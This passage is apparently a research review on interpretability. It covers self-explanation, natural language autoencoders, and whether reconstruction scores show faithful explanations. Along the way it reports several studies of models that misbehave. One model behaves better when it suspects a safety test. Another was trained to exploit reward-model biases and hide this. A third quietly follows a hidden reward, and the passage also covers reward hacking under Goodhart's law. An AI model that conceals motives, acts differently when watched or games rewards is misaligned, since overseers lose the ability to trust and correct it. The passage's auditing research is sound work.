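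The training method may also have put the random version at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 70B model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. They trained the projection the same way, and a small correction may not be enough to make a random projection work.

Even if alignment explains the whole gain, the experiment gave the explainer a better translation of the target's vectors without making the explainer itself more like the target. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) takes this idea further by using one shared explainer with a separate trained adapter for each target model. This explainer is competitive with models that explain themselves, even across model families. Ablations suggest that the adapter supplies the facts drawn from the activation, while tuning the explainer mainly helps it perform the task.

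A translation step can help even when a model explains itself. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* describes an adapter with a few thousand parameters that makes a model's descriptions of its own activations much more reliable. When Li and colleagues trained on 1,024 features per layer, 0.8 percent of the full set, Llama reached 71 percent of its final score on new features, while Qwen reached 35 percent of its own, lower final score. Qwen may have needed the additional data to learn how to translate Llama's vectors into a form it could read.

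### Similarity plotted against performance

Li and colleagues also plotted explainers' activation similarity against their simulation scores and found a generally positive relationship. The correlation between dot-product similarity and simulation score, calculated from the four explainers with listed similarity values, is 0.98 for full activations but 0.41 for new features. The aligned 70B model had the best score of these four on new features, despite a similarity of only 21.5 percent. Li and colleagues describe it as an outlier, but it is one of four data points.

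Four explainers give only three independent comparisons, all on one target. The two most similar explainers, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also share the target's size, architecture and most of its training, so the plots can't separate the effect of similarity from that of belonging to the same family. The simulation score is also an internal agreement score, so a strong correlation would show only that one kind of agreement predicts another. Faithfulness to the target's behaviour would still need to be tested separately.

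### Predicting what the target will do

Li and colleagues' other two tasks do test the explainer's predictions against the target's behaviour. In the patching task, the explainer reads a prompt and receives an activation from a different prompt. It predicts whether inserting that activation would change the target's output, and what the new output would be. In the hint task, the explainer sees a multiple-choice question with a suggested answer and predicts what the target would answer without the suggestion.

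In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had already used a similar test. They trained models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, then trained other models to predict the same responses. The table compares the two approaches by the percentage of correct predictions. For Li and colleagues' tasks, a prediction counts as correct only if both the change and the resulting output are right.

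| Task | Target model | Target predicting itself | Other model predicting the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical prompts (Binder) | Llama 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| Hypothetical prompts (Binder) | GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 70B) |
| Influence of hints (Binder) | Llama 70B | 74.5 | 76.5 (GPT-4o) |
| Patching (Li) | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Patching (Li) | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 (Qwen3-8B) |
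| Removing a hint (Li) | Qwen3-8B | 62.7 | 14.6 (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) |
| Removing a hint (Li) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.2 | 33.1 (Qwen3-8B) |

The patching results support privileged access fairly well. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one model being better at the task or one target being easier to predict. But much of the advantage didn't depend on reading the inserted activation. When Li and colleagues trained explainers without it, Qwen still scored 59.9 percent predicting itself and Llama 45.2 percent. Each did better than the other model did on the same target, even though the other model was given the activation. A copy of the target processes the prompt much as the target does, which may help it predict the answer without any information from the patch.

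The hint task is the exception, because Qwen predicted both models better than Llama did. Li and colleagues point out that each explainer still predicted itself better than it predicted the other model, and they treat this as a different form of privileged access. However, the two models were tested with different hints, "Hint: B" for Llama and "Hint: The answer is B" for Qwen. Removing the hint changed Llama's answer on 37 percent of test questions and Qwen's on 67 percent.

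Llama had also learned very little. After training, it answered its own questions correctly 24.9 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. Its score for getting both parts right was 18.2 percent, slightly below the 21.0 percent it got without training. Qwen's higher score on itself may reflect privileged access, but it could also mean that Qwen's answers were easier to predict.

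### The 2026 null result

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on more varied behaviour. An AI agent looked for unexpected responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to see what caused those responses. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30.

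Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether such edits would change a target's behaviour. Each model trained on 23,944 examples about itself and, in a separate run, on the same number about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. All four trained models approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations without training on either target.

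Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs from Li and colleagues' result on hints. Privileged access may be fragile, or it may take more data to appear on a broad range of questions, because a model first has to learn the target's general tendencies. But the results conflict less than they seem to, because on Li and colleagues' hint task, Qwen predicts itself better than another model does, while Llama does not.

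Other recent work also gives little support for a general advantage. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve models' predictions about their own behaviour, but their tests across models found no consistent advantage for the model predicting itself. In an experiment in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 predicted what other models would do next from records of their past behaviour. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with what the models did, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions from the same records. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another negative result, in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) than that of other models. However, Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage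 for models' own explanations.

### Similarity or special access

A model may predict itself better than an unrelated model can because no other model is as similar to it, even if it has no special access to its own workings. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) compared models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. One model's answers matched another's probabilities better when the two models assigned similar probabilities. After accounting for this similarity, Song and colleagues found no additional match between a model's answers and its own probabilities.

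That would be encouraging for similarity as a surrogate, although the study measured similarity in outputs, not activations. But the study doesn't completely rule out special access. If a model did base its answers on its own probabilities, those answers would still match another model's probabilities more closely when the two models were more alike, so both accounts predict much the same pattern. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) takes the middle position that models have privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but that these experiments don't show that they are aware of how they process information.

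Questions on which two models behave differently are more informative. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a probe on a model's own activations predicts the correctness of that model's answers better than a probe on another model's activations. When the other model was strong, the two probes predicted correctness almost equally well. But models tend to get the same questions right, which can hide an advantage of using a model's own activations, so the study also separately analyzes the questions on which the models disagree.

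### Introspective coupling

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used disagreements between a model and its earlier version. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered questions with and without a hint, then trained it to explain how the hint had affected its answers. This training also changed some of the answers, so the explanations it was learning from became outdated.

Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B both times. The training explanation is "the answer would change to B", while the correct explanation for the trained model is "the answer would remain B". Guo and colleagues checked which of these the trained model gave.

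When they trained on explanations alone, the model described its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. When they also penalised it for changing its answers, it described its current behaviour better, even though all the training explanations described the original. They call this introspective coupling. Where the two descriptions conflicted, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79 percent of the time on the hint questions, 82 percent on moral judgements and 63 percent on refusals.

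They also checked whether the trained model's behaviour had merely become easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen directly on the trained model's behaviour and the correct explanations of it. The copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5 percent of the time. The trained model had never seen those explanations, but it explained itself correctly about 88 percent of the time. The comparison is demanding because the two explainers were almost the same model.

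The effect extended to new behaviour. Guo and colleagues taught a model answers to nonsense science questions without explaining those answers to it. The model then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from these questions 90.5 percent of the time, while a model without the nonsense training predicted the first model's answers only at chance. Binder and colleagues found a weaker effect of the same kind in 2024. After they changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent.

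It is less clear when coupling occurs. Guo and colleagues' main hypothesis is that the training explanations must stay close enough to the model's current behaviour. In one experiment, they continually regenerated the explanations and made a fixed share of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70 percent were correct, but not at 60 percent. Yet it also appeared when they trained Qwen entirely on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which agreed with explanations of the original Qwen on only 53 percent of examples. Qwen's accuracy in describing its own behaviour fell from 88 to 69 percent, but it still described itself better than it described Llama. The results may differ because random errors disrupt coupling more than another model's consistent behaviour does. The first experiment also used a learning rate five times higher.

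The results at higher learning rates are also evidence against the hypothesis, as Guo and colleagues report. The model's behaviour drifted further from the training explanations, but the gap in favour of its current behaviour widened. They also found that LoRA produced coupling only when its correction had a rank of 96 or more. Karvonen and colleagues used a rank of 64, which might help explain their null result. But the two studies tested different things, and Li and colleagues' LoRA explainer was as good at describing features as the fully trained one.

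Guo and colleagues also measured a form of internal agreement under intervention. They replaced activations at many layers and tokens, and recorded how much each replacement shifted the model's answer and the explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.20 in the original model, 0.53 after training on explanations alone, and 0.89 after training with the penalty. Of the two trained models, only the one trained with the penalty showed coupling. This measure is promising as a surrogate because it tests whether the same activations affect both the answer and the explanation. However, three models give only two independent comparisons, and the correlation was weaker for answers without the hint, where it appeared in only one direction of patching.

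### Judging an explanation and choosing an explainer

Coupling may explain why similar models make good explainers. An explainer may partly describe what it would do itself, which is correct whenever the target would do the same. Much of the trained Qwen's success at explaining its original version came from questions on which the two behaved alike. If other explainers work this way, they will tend to fail where the target behaves unusually, which is often the behavior an auditor most wants to understand.

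An explainer's average activation similarity doesn't help in judging individual explanations, because it is the same for all of them. Researchers could calculate similarity for each prompt, but none of these studies tests whether that predicts which explanations are faithful. Agreement in behaviour on a particular question is more informative, as the results for the trained Qwen show. But measuring it on a hint question requires running the target with and without the hint, which already reveals the correct explanation.

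The evidence is better for choosing between explainers, but it doesn't establish trial-level surrogacy. Aligning an explainer's inputs with the target's activations probably helps the explainer read them, so a developer has good reason to try an aligned projection. The results are mixed when the endpoint is the target's behaviour. Across nine comparisons, seven in the table and two from Karvonen and colleagues, the target did better than the other model in five, worse in two and about the same in two. These comparisons are also between a model and an unrelated one, so they don't show whether raising similarity from 80 to 90 percent would make explanations more faithful.

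A more useful experiment would take copies of the target saved at different stages of further training, and train each one to explain the original on the patching task. The copies would share the target's family and size but differ from it by small steps. Researchers could test whether small differences in similarity predict differences in faithfulness. If they repeated the experiment on enough targets, they could also estimate a trial-level R².

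## What a good reconstruction shows about an explanation

Activation similarity can't help an auditor decide which of an explainer's explanations to believe. The score of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) might, because it measures how well its reconstructor rebuilds a particular activation from a particular text. Whether a high score indicates a true explanation depends on what the reconstructor uses in that text.

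### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both halves of an NLA from copies of the target model. The verbalizer is a complete copy. They prompt it to describe a vector and include a placeholder token in the prompt. A language model normally turns each token into a vector before the first layer, but the researchers replace the placeholder's vector with the activation, multiplied by a fixed constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets of text.

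The reconstructor is a copy of the target that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the snippets inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear transformation turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. The reconstructor is not given the text that the target was reading.

A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the target model writes nonsense, because the target has never received one of its own middle-layer activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on explanations written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut passages off at random points, record the target's activation at the last token, and ask Opus which features of the passage a language model would be using at that point to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write Opus's answer from the activation,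 and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the answer. At this stage the verbalizer is imitating guesses by a model that has read the passage but not the activation.

Joint training then improves the reconstruction. At each step, the verbalizer describes a batch of activations and the reconstructor tries to rebuild them from the descriptions. The reconstructor is trained by regression to reduce its squared error. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. A penalty discourages it from straying far from the writing it learned in the warm start. The warm start and the penalty keep the text readable, which the reconstruction reward alone doesn't require. For Gemma-3-27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised the fraction of variance explained (FVE) from 0.38 to 0.71.

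FVE is an average over many activations. The score for a single explanation is the distance between one activation and its reconstruction. To test whether this score predicts faithfulness, a researcher could take several hundred explanations from one finished NLA, sort them by reconstruction error, and check whether those with the lowest error contain more true claims. The experiments below test this only indirectly, by altering explanations, using them to steer the model, or giving them to someone with a task to complete.

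### Deleting and changing claims

The most relevant favourable evidence comes from deleting claims from explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each explanation into claims about the passage and check them. They then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. One related false claim, in an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention.

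Both trends were noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on individual claims. They found two other signs of truth that don't need a reconstructor. Claims were true more often when they were about the general theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed claims instead of deleting them. Deleting a claim can remove a whole topic, whereas changing one detail leaves the topic in place and tests whether the reconstruction depends on that detail. He used a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and this score:

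score = (cosine between activation and reconstruction − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

The score's floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from other passages, so 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match. The explanations averaged 0.84. A language model then replaced each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative, one at a time. Dingeto counted a claim as grounded if replacing it lowered the score by more than a set threshold.

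| Smallest drop that counts | Grounded claims |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% |

The quality of the edits greatly affects how grounded an explanation appears. The editor in the main audit made clean changes 99 percent of the time. Another model tested as an editor did so only 68 percent of the time. It often also rewrote the surrounding text, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold.

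Dingeto treats the 2 percent figure as a lower bound because reconstruction isn't very sensitive. In a control that added candidate topics to an explanation and ranked them by reconstruction, the correct topic ranked first only 28 percent of the time, although the activation was known to contain it. If the main audit also detected only 28 percent of the claims that matter, the true share would still be a small minority, about 6 to 15 percent depending on the threshold.

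One reason may be that the activation doesn't contain most of these details. After correcting for guessing, a linear probe recovered the general meaning of a passage about 18 percent of the time and specific facts about 6 percent of the time. The reconstruction score also depends mostly on general meaning. Paraphrasing an explanation preserved 89 percent of the score, while masking its content words left only 4 percent.

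The deletion and flipping results are compatible, because true claims can matter more on average even if most individual claims make no measurable difference. The experiments also used different NLAs. Together, the results suggest that a good reconstruction is decent evidence that an explanation has the right subject, but weak evidence for any particular name, number or quotation in it.

Generating several explanations of the same activation and keeping the one that scores best would help an auditor little, even if the score measured truthfulness well, because the explanations would be about equally truthful. When Dingeto had a language model pick the most truthful of five explanations, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7 to 68.8 percent, according to a separate judge.

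### Steering the model with an edited explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an explanation's content is related to the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it rhymed this with a line about a starving rabbit. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA explanation mentioned a rabbit.

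The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation h:

new activation = h + α‖h‖ × (ĥ_edited − ĥ_original) ÷ ‖ĥ_edited − ĥ_original‖

The two ĥ terms are the reconstructions, and α sets the strength of the change. When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time. In other cases, the model wrote odd lines, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

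This could happen because a vector made from text about mice makes the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt had a formula rewarding even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting vectors, it gave odd numbers more often than when they used a random vector. The edit contained no numbers, so it can't have worked by promoting a particular answer. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small details of the setup and didn't appear to replicate on the public version of the model.

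These results show that some explanations describe information that affects the output. It was the steering that showed this, not the reconstruction score.

### Readings of test awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, and it may not mention its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such suspicions in Opus 4.6 by running the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response. They counted a response as showing awareness of a test if at least one of its 50 explanations referred to one. A language model graded the explanations and agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 explanations.

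Nobody can observe directly whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed the conditions in three ways that should raise or lower that belief:

- They compared tests with real use. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16 percent of responses on a test of destructive coding and on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1 percent of ordinary conversations.
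- They added a vector to the model's activations that represented being tested. On all six tests, awareness rose when they added it and fell when they subtracted it.
- They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, for instance by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a request from someone in a laboratory. Awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise.

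The low rate in ordinary conversations is more impressive than it looks, because one false mention in 50 explanations is enough to flag a response. If false mentions occurred independently in 1 percent of explanations, about 39 percent of conversations would be flagged. A flag rate under 1 percent implies fewer than about one false mention in 5,000 explanations.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but deny that this shows a belief, because a state that represented artificial prompts or exam-style formatting would differ in the same way. This is a strong objection to the comparisons between tests and real use and between original and rewritten prompts. It is somewhat weaker against the steering experiment, because the researchers derived the steering vector from two matched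 prompts, only one of which included a statement that the model was being tested.

The readings also miss cases. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, it wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. This is partly because the readings sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. But even explanations of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. So an auditor shouldn't conclude that the model suspected nothing just because the explanations don't mention a test.

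### Finding a planted motive

Another experiment had a known answer. Anthropic researchers had already trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study described 52 biases of reward models, which grade a language model's responses during training. The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this.

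Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate this model. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one. In a typical success, the agent got the model to show one of its odd behaviors, ran the NLA on the response, and found explanations that mentioned known biases of reward models.

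The NLA helped agents connect an odd habit to the underlying motive, but it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help them further. When they could search all of the training data, they mostly looked through the later stages of training, and the NLA raised their win rate. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An explanation of one layer can therefore omit the motive even if the reconstruction is good.

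The information in the explanation may also have come from the verbalizer itself instead of the activation. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the planted motive, so it had also learned about the invented study. Denamganaï cites work showing that the output of such systems often reflects the system's own knowledge instead of what the activation contains. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to find the motive, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the explanation describes that activation.

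### True accounts and close rivals

Denamganaï tested whether explanations help a reader reject false accounts that are close to the truth. Qwen2.5-7B read part of a real conversation and wrote a short, true account of one aspect of it. It then wrote up to eight rivals to that account by changing one or two claims in it. For example, if the true account is that the user is asking about trademark rules, a rival might be that the user is asking about copyright rules.

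A different language model acted as the judge. It read the NLA explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation and chose the account that best fitted it. Its score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Some false accounts can give themselves away through their wording, so Denamganaï repeated each test with an explanation from another conversation. This gives a floor, and

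gain = (score − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

He also ran an easier test in which the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations. The table gives the results for 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. The first two rows are for the judge, and the third is for a linear probe that reads the activation directly.

| Evidence | Score against other conversations | Score against close rivals | Floor for close rivals | Gain against close rivals |
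|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the conversation | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
| NLA explanation | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |
| Activation, read by a probe | 0.857 | 0.658 | 0.586 | 17.3% |

The explanation usually let the judge identify the conversation but gave it little help in separating true details from false ones. It came from the same NLA whose explanations scored 0.84 for reconstruction in Dingeto's audit. The judge did better with explanations from an NLA for Gemma-3-12B, but the gain was still only about 26 percent. Other ways of turning the activation into text didn't solve the problem. The gain was 19 percent with an Activation Oracle for Gemma, which received only the general request "Describe this text", and at most 7 percent with the logit lens.

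Denamganaï kept only rivals that a model reading the transcript had rejected, which partly explains the near-perfect result for the transcript. The verbalizer accounts for at most part of the shortfall, because the probe didn't do much better, and its gain was no longer distinguishable from zero when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts. Many of the details may be missing from the activation, or present in a form that a linear probe can't read. Whatever the cause, an explanation that yields a good reconstruction can describe the right conversation and still give an auditor little help in checking a particular statement about it.

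### Whether a hint caused the answer

A reader could check every account in those tests against the transcript without an NLA, so Denamganaï added a test about the cause of the model's behaviour. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, once without a hint and once with each of four kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer D.

In some cases the model chose B without the hint and D with it, so the hint caused the answer. In matched controls, the hint pointed to B and the model stayed with B. In both kinds of case, the transcript shows a hint followed by the suggested letter. Telling them apart requires the model's answer without the hint, which the judge never saw.

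A judge who knows the subject could cheat on this test by calling the hint the cause whenever it was wrong. Hints that changed the answer always pointed to a wrong option, while hints in the controls often pointed to the right one, so this strategy would score 0.82 on one of the two sets of questions. Denamganaï therefore also scored the test using only cases where the hint was wrong, on which the strategy scores 0.5.

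A linear probe found useful information in the activation. On the two sets of questions it scored 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where guessing would score 0.5. Methods that read the NLA explanation gained no more than 8 percent over their floors. None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that the model was about to answer.

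Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, found a similar gap with survey questions and social pressure. Some prompts described a person who preferred a particular option, and others said that most people had chosen it. A simple classifier based on the words in the explanation could identify the model's answer almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.98. But it scored only 0.577 to 0.601 at detecting whether the pressure had changed the answer, about the same as it could from the answer alone. Probes on the same activations scored 0.683 for the prompts describing a person and 0.859 for those citing the majority opinion.

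On another dataset, the explanations seemed to reveal much more about whether the pressure had worked, with scores between 0.829 and 0.920. But that dataset contained only 32 distinct claims, and the model changed its answer nearly half the time, so Sood suspects that the outcomes there were simply easier to predict.

Sood also tested the reconstruction score on this kind of causal claim. He added to each explanation a sentence saying either that the user's opinion had changed the model's answer or that it had not. The reconstruction was no better with the true sentence than with the false one, and it was worse with either than with an unrelated sentence. An auditor couldn't have used the score to tell which causal claim was right.

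The probes had an advantage over the text because the researchers trained them on this exact question, while the verbalizer had to write without knowing what anyone would ask. Denamganaï also looked at only one position in the prompt, and an explanation of another token might have mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, developed NLAs that can use several layers and positions, and improved results on a group of auditing tests that includes whether a hint misled the model. Some of the information may therefore have been missing because the text explained only a single activation.

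A language model used as a judge can also miss a signal that is present in the explanations. Sood tested this by planting a unique word in every explanation from cases where the pressure had worked. His judge picked the right explanation from a pair only 43 percent of the time for Qwen and 70.5 percent for Gemma, so he relied on classifiers instead. Denamganaï's judges passed a similar check.

### Why relabelling doesn't change the score

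Denamganaï also proves in four steps that no reconstruction score, however high, guarantees that a reader will learn the truth from an explanation.

1. Take any NLA. For an activation h, the verbalizer V writes the text V(h), and the reconstructor R turns it into the vector R(V(h)).
2. Choose a rule σ that replaces each possible text with another, without ever giving two texts the same replacement. Because no two texts are merged, a reverse rule σ⁻¹ can recover the original.
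3. Build a second NLA. Its verbalizer writes σ(V(h)), and its reconstructor applies σ⁻¹ to the text before using R.
4. The second NLA returns R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))). Since σ⁻¹ undoes σ, this equals R(V(h)), the same vector as before.

The two NLAs produce the same reconstruction of every activation, so they score the same on FVE, cosine similarity and any other metric that compares activations with their reconstructions.

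Suppose σ swaps the words "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they appear. The first NLA correctly writes that the user is asking about trademark rules, and the second writes "copyright rules" instead. The second reconstructor swaps the words back, so it loses nothing. A human reader doesn't know about the swap and wrongly believes the user is asking about copyright. If σ instead replaced each text with one chosen at random, the explanation would give the reader no information about the conversation.

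This matters for judging individual explanations as well as for comparing NLAs. Suppose the first NLA's best reconstructions come from its most truthful explanations. Each corresponding explanation in the second NLA has the same reconstruction score, but the highest-scoring ones might be the most misleading. An auditor therefore can't assume that the score is a good guide to truthfulness in one NLA because it was in another with the same FVE.

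The proof shows that such an NLA is possible, but not that training will produce one. Denamganaï notes that reconstruction and usefulness to a reader could still be correlated among NLAs that people train. The penalty for drifting from the warm start is separate from the reconstruction score, so it can favour one NLA over the other. It should discourage gibberish, but it would probably do little to prevent a swap between two ordinary words such as "trademark" and "copyright".

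Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translating explanations into French reduced FVE only slightly, which suggests that their reconstructors mostly respond to ordinary meaning. But in practice, an NLA can also reconstruct well from implausible text. Zhang and Turner, in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, found that an NLA warm-started on implausible statements reconstructed nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible.

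### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction rewards a description for identifying an activation, which is a different task from explaining it. Their example is an explanation with two parts. One part states that apologetic words such as "sorry" trigger the activation, and the other interprets the activation as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, someone could replace the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction, regardless of whether the claim was true.

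They contrast this with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. When the researchers replaced its internal features for Texas with features for California, it answered Sacramento. The intervention tested a claim about what the Texas features did and could have refuted it.

Šekrst and Geld also question how much the deletion results show. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the input text, so the results don't apply to claims about the model's reasoning. False claims related to the passage also helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones did. The reconstructor may therefore be responding to how close a claim is to the passage's subject, and true claims may help most because they are usually closest.

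Their argument is convincing for claims about causes and purposes, and Sood's added sentences illustrate the problem well. It is less convincing for claims about what an activation contains. If the activation at the end of the first line represents a planned rhyme, an explanation that names the rhyme helps identify the activation and gives the reader some information about what the model may do next. The score can therefore provide some evidence for such a claim, although it may be weak if the rhyme accounts for only a small part of the activation.

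Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good reconstruction as proof. They recommend using NLAs to find hypotheses, reading the explanations for recurring themes, and checking the results by other methods. Their best example is an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the explanations referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the only obvious clue in the prompt, the word "vodka". The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language, and they found such pairs when they searched it.

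Someone using a method that only answers questions would have struggled to think of the right one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that an unprompted reference to Russian is better evidence than a yes to "Does the model think the user is Russian?", because the question suggests an answer.

Šekrst and Geld reply that this defence works best where it is least needed. Researchers can search training data to explain a strange change of language, but they have no similar record of whether a deployed model is hiding an objective or believes it is in a test. This is a serious limitation, but researchers can still test such claims by predicting what the model should do if the claim is true, changing the relevant activation and checking whether the model does it. The result may not settle whether the state is a belief, but it can rule out an explanation that predicts the wrong behaviour.

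The two sides disagree more about how often other checks will be available than about the score. A source of hypotheses can be valuable even if many of them are wrong, as long as they are fairly easy to check. The researchers who found the faulty training data relied on repeated references to Russian and then on the data itself. They didn't need to know whether any particular explanation had a high reconstruction score.

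Šekrst and Geld propose a check that makes more limited use of the reconstructor. An auditor would edit the part of the explanation that describes what the activation does. If the reconstruction didn't change, the auditor would mark that part as unverified. If it did, the auditor would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether its behaviour changed as the edited explanation predicted. Many claims might never reach the steering stage, since few of the specific claims in Dingeto's audit affected the reconstruction. Failed steering would also be hard to interpret, because steering worked only about half the time even in the rhyme experiment.

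## What happens when explainers are trained to agree

Developers train NLAs to raise the reconstruction score, so the score is a target as well as a measurement. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it.

### How much a correlated score can deliver

A mild form of the problem comes from selection alone. Suppose a developer trains many explainers, and each one's agreement score A is its faithfulness F plus unrelated noise N. The developer picks an explainer with a score of a. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies the models that grade a language model's responses during training, gives a formula for what to expect:

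expected F = average F + (a − average A) × variance of F ÷ (variance of F + variance of N)

The fraction equals the square of the correlation between A and F. If the correlation is 0.7, the fraction is 0.49, so an explainer that scores 10 points above average will probably be only about 5 points more faithful than average.

This is disappointing but not dangerous, because a higher score still means more faithfulness on average. But in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the true reward eventually fell as the proxy rose, which this formula can't explain. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the mild form regressional Goodhart and distinguishes it from extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the score beyond the range where the correlation held. This failure may not be visible under weak optimisation. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formally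 defines the worst case as one in which the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum as the required score rises towards its maximum.

Training is more likely than selection to produce behaviour outside the familiar range, because it creates behaviour that wasn't in the original sample. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) accounts for this in its definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions produced by a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

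One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars affect everyone else's journey. Under ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the slip roads, which kept motorway traffic moving fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. In all five environments tested, training on the proxy alone led to a lower true reward than the base policy's.

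Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the result:

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × D)) ÷ r

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, D measures how far the new behaviour has moved from that policy, and both gains are in standard deviations under that policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 1. If D is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. If D is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2) ÷ 0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

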